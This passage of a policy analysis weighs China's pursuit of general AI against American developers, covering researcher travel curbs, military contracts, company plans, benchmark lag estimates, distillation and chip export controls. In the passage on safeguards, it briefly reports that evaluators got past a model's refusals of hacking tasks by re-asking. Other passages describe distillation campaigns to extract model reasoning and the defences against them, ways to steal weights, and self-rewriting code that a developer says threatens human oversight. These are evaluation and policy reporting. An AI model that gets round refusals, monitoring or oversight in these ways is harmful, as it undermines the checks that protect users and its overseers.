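The state's treatment of researchers is the most worrying item for anyone using the checklist. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says that government agencies had begun to require some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Beijing had long required this of nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but it was new to include private firms and to choose people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

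The rules have since become tighter. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that exit rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, some AI and chip executives have also learned that their spouses and children need permission to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. The sources expected the list to grow but did not know whether the same standard applied to every family.

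These people can still change jobs, start companies and speak in public, so the state has not drafted them. Fear of losing technology is enough to explain the travel restrictions. Earlier in the year Beijing had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two Manus founders from leaving China during the investigation. But to restrict travel, officials have to decide who matters most, and a government that later wanted to draft researchers would start with those people.

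### What the army buys

The army's contracts are one place to look for signs that it is sponsoring general AI. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The 2,090 notices that gave a value added up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. By comparison, China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year.

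Old defence firms and institutes hold 11 of the top 15 places on the list. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those had been founded since 2010. The number of notices from May to December rose by a fifth between 2023 and 2024, so the army's demand is growing, though from a low base.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of the army's requests to suppliers from the same two years. The army wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers. It also wanted to find American ships and submarines, create and detect deepfakes, and predict unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over 200 miles.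 Budgets were mostly small, deadlines often fell within three to six months, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

When the Chinese army asks for a prototype within six months, it is looking for technology that nearly works already. Almost all of what it seeks is narrow AI, or existing language models adapted to a military task. However, both studies cover only public documents, and a secret military programme for general AI would not publish its requests to suppliers. The studies are good evidence about the army's ordinary business, but they could easily miss whatever it would most want to hide.

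### What the companies say they want

Chinese companies are much more open than the state about wanting general AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is probably one of its most prominent advocates in China, according to ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. But use of the term "AGI" may not reflect a serious interest in general AI. The same article describes an online community nominally devoted to AGI whose list of 129 recommended foreign sources leans heavily towards investment and Silicon Valley business.

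Zhipu has the most detailed plan. In June 2026 one of its technical leads said "Our mission is to obtain AGI", as The Standard's *After Anthropic shutdown, China's Z.ai closes frontier gap* reported. The next month Tang announced in a staff memo a two-year effort in which the company would put research ahead of quick profits. He defines general AI as the combined intelligence of all humanity, able to produce ideas as original as relativity, which most people would call superintelligence.

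One part of the plan is "fully self training". Because good human-written data is running out, Zhipu would have its models generate training data and compete with one another to produce new knowledge. It would also let a system rewrite its own code inside a sealed test environment, so that human engineers no longer limited the pace. This amounts to recursive self-improvement, though the plan doesn't use the term. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reports that Tang has since used it, calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to general AI and warning that it creates new risks for human oversight. His July memo also promised to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably in yuan, on understanding how models reach their decisions. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) reports that Zhipu had raised HK$31.4 billion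 two days before the memo, to be spent by the end of 2027. If Tang keeps his promise, about a third of that sum would go on this one kind of safety research, which seems a lot for any developer.

The timing of Tang's memo is a reason for some doubt. Early investors in Zhipu had just become free to sell their shares, and ambitious goals help support a share price, as American developers also know. The day before the memo, the founder of MiniMax, another newly listed developer, announced that he would take no salary until his company reached general AI. National Business Daily pointed out that both companies' share prices faced the same test as restrictions on selling ended.

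Alibaba's plans are harder to dismiss because they are backed by so much money and equipment. In September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path towards artificial superintelligence. According to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*, the company plans models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of its current largest. It also announced a new chip, due for mass production in early 2027, that it says can work in clusters of up to 500,000. Wu wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, which would use roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors.

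Alibaba also claimed progress on self-improvement. Over a month, its model went through 33 automated rounds of designing experiments, checking data and correcting errors. Alibaba (2026) says this raised the model's score on a well-known index from 40 to 45. No outsider appears to have confirmed how little help the model had. Even if the claim is accurate, a five-point gain in a month does not show that progress is compounding, which would require each round to make the next one faster or better. Alibaba gave no figures for the separate rounds.

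### The money side by side

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in AI, and by mid-2026 it had spent half of that, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026). The table compares its expected spending with that of its largest rivals, converted at about seven yuan to the dollar.

| Companies | Capital spending | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 209 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Goldman Sachs forecast for the 2027 financial year, in 叶 |
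| ByteDance | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | Plan for 2026, as the Financial Times reported in December 2025 |
| Tencent | 77 billion yuan ($11 billion) | Actual spending in 2024 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | $650 billion | Announced plans for 2026, in Brookings |

Together, the three Chinese companies spend about a tenth as much as the four American ones. The comparison is rough, since the years differ, the American total includes things like Amazon's warehouses, and building costs less in China. But the American plans have also grown since Brookings wrote, and Tom's Hardware put them at about $725 billion after the first-quarter results. No plausible correction would close the gap. The United States looks more like it is staking its economy on reaching general AI than China does.

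Beijing could narrow the gap by pooling its companies' resources, as a crash programme would, but there is no sign that it is doing so. Alibaba's head of data centres said in August that hardly any chips were idle, because they were all training models or answering customers' requests. A state in a desperate hurry would presumably have diverted some of the chips serving customers.

### How the Party steers, and where it doesn't

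Private companies in China have less protection from the state than those in America. The Communist Party has cells inside large firms, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in some of them. Developers must register chatbots with the cyberspace regulator before offering them to the public. The law also requires organisations to help the intelligence services when asked. In September 2026 the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by InternetUA.

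Johnson sees these companies as part of a "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets the standards for testing models. The state does have these powers, but they would also serve a campaign to put AI into factories. Officials have mostly used them to favour Chinese chips, keep technology at home and control what chatbots say.

Within those limits, companies make their own decisions. Wu announced that Alibaba would build superintelligence, though no major state plan calls for the company to do so. Zhipu has raised its prices several times in a year when Beijing wanted cheap AI everywhere. Tang's memo says that AI must "serve national strategy", but Chinese executives routinely use such phrases, and Zhipu sells a good deal to government offices.

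Companies also avoid risks that a state programme would order them to take. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a translated transcript of a public discussion in Beijing that January between researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. In it, Tencent's Yao Shunyu complained that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. He said they can usually do something within months once someone else has proved it possible, but too few will gamble on a new approach. He blamed the business environment and culture. A government determined to reach general AI first would fund risky research itself, and BIGAI is one of the few places where the Chinese government visibly does.

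### Why the models are open

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, largely for business reasons. Brookings explains that a free model attracts developers around the world, to whom the company then sells support and computing. Openness also earns a young firm a reputation it could not get through advertising. Foreign customers who hesitate to send their data to a server in China can run an open model on their own machines. A company short of chips can also let its users supply the computing.

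Politics also helps Chinese companies. In June 2026, a day after Anthropic shut off its most advanced models worldwide, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone may download and use to sell services. Tang called the shutdown "deeply regrettable" and argued in his memo that advanced AI should not belong to a few people who can take it back. GLM-5.2 was attractive to governments worried about depending on American companies.

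The openness of Chinese AI development is hard to reconcile with a secret effort to reach general AI first. Anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can study it, copy its design and train it further, and American developers do. Chinese companies also publish technical reports that explain many of their methods, and the Chinese government encourages openness.

A defender of the race argument can reply that a company that is behind would choose openness. It loses little by giving away a model that isn't the best, and it takes business from the leader. On this view, Chinese companies will stop releasing their models openly once they lead, and Alibaba has already kept some of its largest models closed. If several companies stopped releasing their best work at about the same time, that would be worth taking seriously, although they might only want more revenue.

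### Scoring the checklist

Publication continues, and the chips are spread among competing companies and a state network that distributes its own capacity across provinces. Alibaba's planned clusters would make it easier to concentrate chips later, but Alibaba would own them and use them to serve paying customers. The sign about researchers is partly present, because the state now controls the movements of some researchers, though it has not conscripted them.

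Secrecy is the one sign that nobody can score properly, because a well-kept secret leaves no visible evidence. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests, as personal speculation, that a huge military command complex near the capital might hide a data centre for general AI. He rightly concedes that the Party would conceal the evidence if such a programme existed, but this means that a lack of evidence can never count against his idea. A hidden data centre would still need chips and people. China is short of the best chips, and its best-known researchers are still giving talks and raising money.

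Outsiders cannot see classified contracts, what runs inside an ordinary data centre, or whether officials use a company's models before anyone else does. A modest programme in a few existing buildings could go unnoticed for years. A programme capable of overtaking the American companies would probably be too big to hide for that long, unless it had found a way to build general AI with far fewer resources.

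This assessment could change quickly. Beijing already knows which researchers it would want, and within weeks it could order companies to hand over chips or stop releasing models. Outsiders would probably notice a halt in releases first, because developers worldwide are waiting to download the next model.

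## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Most leading Chinese models are free to download, so outsiders can test them thoroughly, but they still disagree about how far behind the models are. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that it had largely gone, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A month later the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model by far. Despite its headline, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) gave several reasons to doubt that the lead had gone.

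These figures are relevant to the second step in the race argument, that China could reach general AI before the United States. People disagree about how far behind Chinese models are partly because they dispute the facts, but more because they measure different things.

### Turning scores into months

The lag is the time between the dates when American and Chinese models first reached a given score. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index until May 2024, so China was 14 months behind.

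Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds this index from the results of dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last time the best American score was no higher, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In December 2025, when the data end, the best Chinese models scored about 145. The best American score had last been near that level in April, just before OpenAI released o3, so the lag was more than eight months. The lag grows by a day every day until a better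 Chinese model comes out and then drops suddenly, so measuring it in the week of a big Chinese release gives a low figure.

A quicker way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which the best score on the index rises. Epoch AI puts that rate at about 14 points a year since September 2024, and some estimates are nearer 15. That is roughly 1.2 points a month, so a gap of 5 points is about four months. Epoch AI found that progress was about half as fast before April 2024, when the same gap would have meant nearly eight months. So when progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability. And if a follower stays six months behind while progress doubles in speed, its gap in points doubles.

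The two methods can give different answers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. The short cut would convert 8 points to six and a half to seven months. The results probably differ because models improve in jumps. Just after the leader makes a large jump, the gap in points is wide, even though the leader was at the follower's level only recently. Epoch AI also compared open models with closed ones from any country. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, but it counts American open-weight models on the open side and Alibaba's closed models on the closed side.

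Percentages are less useful than either method. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (The Next Web) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, and by October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3%. These figures are differences in score and don't measure time. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's figure of 2.7%, which comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In March the top American model was rated 1,503 there and the top Chinese model 1,464. A percentage of such a rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. The 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, though the votes are on the sort of question that ordinary users ask.

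### Recent estimates

Two government bodies have published detailed tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), calculates figures for Kimi K3 on two indexes.

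| Estimate by | Chinese models | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
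| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

CAISI assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of the model solving the task is σ(θ − δ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

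DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The two sets of figures differ because they come from different tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, close to GPT-5.5, but every good model gets nearly full marks on these contests, so they can't show which is better. On an unpublished set of abstract puzzles it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%, and on CAISI's private programming test 44% to 78%. CAISI had committed itself to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But it gave cybersecurity as much weight as mathematics, which lowered V4 Pro's score. CAISI belongs to the US government, which is competing with China, but it also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

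AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the network attack. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and it doesn't claim to know whether open models will make the same large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

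Kimi K3 has since gone further than GLM-5.2. In a joint test by the two agencies, it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. But it failed the hardest levels of a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, and it was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

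The two figures for Kimi K3 in the table also show how much the choice of index matters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that rates models, gave K3 13 points more than Moonshot's previous model. More than half of the company's index is agent work and short coding problems, and scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards Epoch's index, K3 still scored lower than an OpenAI model seven months older.

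Later results look worse for China. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tied with K3 at 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late autumn, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind the leading American one, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, about the average lag for Chinese models since 2023.

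### What bends the measure

Developers everywhere tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls this the industry standard and says many companies buy training data for the tests they do badly on. If all developers tuned equally, the measured lag would hardly change. The drop in DeepSeek's results on private tests suggests that DeepSeek gained more from tuning than American developers did, but a model that was simply weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks would show the same drop. Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for K3, none of which tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents.

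Comparisons of released models understate China's lag because American companies have stronger models that they haven't yet released. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, only in June. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for such delays, and cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. The two months are the author's personal estimate, which outsiders have no good way of checking.

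Safeguards probably also make the American lead look smaller than it is. American developers train their public models to refuse some requests about weapons and hacking, so a tester who uses the public version may record a failure where the same model without safeguards could have succeeded. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. For someone worried about criminals, though, the public version is the right one to test, and a hacker may get more use from an open model that complies than from a more capable one that refuses.

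Other choices make Chinese models look worse. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. It also gave each model the same allowance of text to read and write, regardless of price. At the developers' advertised rates, one run of the network exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the same money, although the extra tries might not get it past a step it lacks the knowledge to complete.

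### Distillation

One reason the lag stays short may be distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique with its own R1 model in January 2025, when it trained a much smaller Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems in a well-known mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without R1's help.

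American developers say Chinese companies have been distilling their models, or training new models on their outputs, on an industrial scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek, and repeated the charge to Congress a year later. Google reported in February 2026 that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract its reasoning, but did not publicly name a Chinese company. Anthropic has given the most detail. In February 2026, according to ChinaTalk, it disclosed 16 million exchanges with Chinese companies, about 13 million of them with MiniMax, and in September it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

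Several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, and Heffernan reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and the company has an interest in the matter because it publicly argues for tighter export controls and action against distillation. But the Chinese regulator's own investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot over their use of Claude makes it hard to believe that Anthropic invented all of it.

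Much less is known about how much ability distillation transfers than about whether it happens. The best-known estimate, which ChinaTalk explains, comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling of compute. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months.

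That leaves 6.5 months, almost exactly the lag others observe. The close match is a little suspicious, because the calculation leaves out Chinese engineers' skill at saving compute, published research and staff who change employers. If those shorten the lag much, either distillation shortens it by less than 6.5 months or the compute advantage lengthens it by more than 13. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones, since companies with more compute can run more experiments. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans at all. With so little evidence, a true figure of nine months or 18 wouldn't be very surprising.

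Distillation works especially well for programming, because a developer can run the copied code and keep only what works. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have copied most in programming and are closest to the Americans there. Gradient Flow, however, considers the American advantage in coding agents large. Kimi K3's strong coding scores support ChinaTalk's view of the gap. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. One plausible reason is that American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave Chinese companies with few good examples to copy.

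Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. It also expects distillers to find ways round the new defences, and some exist already. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and the actions a model takes while programming stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences hold, the lag should widen in 2027. If it does, it will be difficult to tell which measure was responsible, because Washington tightened Chinese companies' access to rented American chips in the same months.

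### Published methods and stolen weights

Followers also learn in ways that don't require illicit copying. Epoch AI lists gossip, researchers who move between companies, and attempts to rebuild a product from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed in September 2024 that models could improve by reasoning at length before answering, several other developers soon built their own reasoning models, with DeepSeek taking about four months. Knowing that a method works helps a follower a lot, because it can stop using compute on the alternatives. Waiting also lowers costs, because suppliers often sell older training data to everyone at a discount.

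Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, would be far more sudden. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and the largest American models are probably only a few times bigger. A thief who copied the weights would have the model's abilities at once, without its developer's external safeguards. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that companies could not yet protect them against the most capable state hackers.

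There seems to be no confirmed public case of China stealing a frontier model's weights. In the best-known prosecution, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 over documents on chips and data centres. But a careful thief would not release a stolen model, so it would never appear in measurements of the lag. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely, and could not learn from the weights alone how to train the next one.

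### From today's lag to general AI

The lag is usually measured as the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level can be quite different, so a six-month lag today does not mean that China would build general AI six months after the United States. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was about five months behind in July, but on past trends Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The forecast is rough, because the score for Mythos was converted from Anthropic's version of the index. Recursive self-improvement could make the difference much larger. Followers would also be unable to distil the leader's best system if the leader kept it for its own research.

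How China keeps up matters as much as the size of the gap. Copying helps Chinese companies stay close, but it helps less as the gap narrows, and to take the lead they would need advances of their own. Epoch's index fits this pattern, since every model at the top from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, even though Chinese companies were sometimes only four months behind. On this evidence, it is possible but unlikely that a Chinese company will reach general AI first, as long as large language models are the route and American developers keep going.

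Either condition could fail. If Wuhan's experiments with learning from the physical world proved to be the better route, today's benchmark scores would be a poor guide to who was ahead. A six-month lead is also short compared with the uncertainty about when general AI will arrive, so one unexpected discovery in Hangzhou or Beijing could outweigh it. If American developers stopped altogether, Chinese ones would eventually pass them, but they would advance more slowly without a leader to follow. How much more slowly would depend largely on how many good chips they could get.

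## Chips, electricity and export controls

Compute is the easiest for outsiders to watch of all the things a country needs to build general AI, because it is expensive, hard to hide and comes in units that analysts can count. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it had 200,000 chips and $7 billion worth of hardware, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. The cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year.

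AI chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so data centres need cooling equipment that satellites can see. Epoch AI judged from a satellite image taken in August 2026 that another building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was running. Its evidence included coloured smears made by the moving fans on the building's cooling towers.

A data centre's cooling fans don't show what the chips inside are working on, and a national total of compute is a poor guide to how much the best developer has. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) points out that the leading developers don't have most AI compute. But anyone who hopes to reach general AI through large models has to start building data centres years ahead, so compute is a useful early sign.

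### Counting the chips

AI chips vary widely in computing power, so analysts convert them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI takes its chip counts from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so it repeats the calculation with different plausible values and reports the median and a range covering 90% of the results.

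Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025. Estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 5 million. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.
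- About 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to a count from customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives China 15% and the United States 75%, but that count dates from early 2025 and China's share has been falling.

Two ChinaTalk analysts estimated China's AI computing power by different methods, without seeing each other's results. One added up every chip China could have obtained by any means, and the other worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and everyday use. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the second analyst admits to a good deal of guessing and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

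*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100s. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. A fair guess is that China had between one and three million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, when the United States had about 14 million.

The gap in yearly additions is wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei, which makes China's best AI chips, to ship 880,000. Nvidia's total would exceed what the whole world had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's own chips, supplied by Broadcom, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected total for the year.

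### Four years of export controls

Export controls are American rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Early rules covered equipment or named particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that R1 was built on.

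The department tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast memory but less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic power. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth. In December 2024 Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. In April 2025 it began to require a licence to export the H20, which stopped sales.

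Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 chip in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of it. That September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. China's commerce ministry called the change "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*). Less than two weeks later Beijing announced wider controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other industries need. A truce that autumn suspended the subsidiary rule and much of the Chinese retaliation.

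On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but better memory, in return for a quarter of the revenue. This was by far the largest loosening of export controls since 2022. Beijing again limited purchases, which Brookings attributes to a wish to protect China's own chipmakers. By the time the Institute for Progress wrote about the sales, Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China and was reportedly moving production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

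The latest step came on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for the Shenzhen summit. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the new rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that Chinese companies use. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, because Washington thinks chips are more likely to be diverted to China from those countries. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance runs Douyin, China's version of TikTok, so much of the rule's effect may depend on how officials interpret the exemption.

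The rule's effect also depends on the Commerce Department, which must enforce it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Commerce had resisted it for some time, according to CNN's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the first good-faith attempt in a year and a half to close loopholes.

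### Smuggled and rented chips

Each tightening of export controls has made smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total amount smuggled in two ways. The first starts with exports that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had to guess what fraction of all smuggling is reported, and used a middle value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the amount each might sell.

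The first method gives about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. However, customs records from two countries often differ for more ordinary reasons.

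Renting chips abroad was simpler, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asia, where Chinese customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that chips rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

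If officials enforce the rule well, it could therefore deprive China of more compute than ending smuggling would. Enforcement will be difficult because about 9 million H100-equivalents are available for rent worldwide, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and a Chinese company can sign up through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller.

### What holds Huawei back

Without foreign chips, China would depend on Huawei and a few smaller makers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range. Using assumptions generous to Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly put the company's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027.

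Memory is the main bottleneck for now. A processor can only work as fast as data reach it, so makers of AI chips put stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the export controls of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, half will use a slower type of memory and about 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

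The other bottleneck is chipmaking equipment. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and China can't buy them. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines and prints some layers in several passes, which is slow and produces more faulty chips. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Huawei avoided this limit for a while by obtaining processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and a teardown found them in Huawei's leading chip of 2025.

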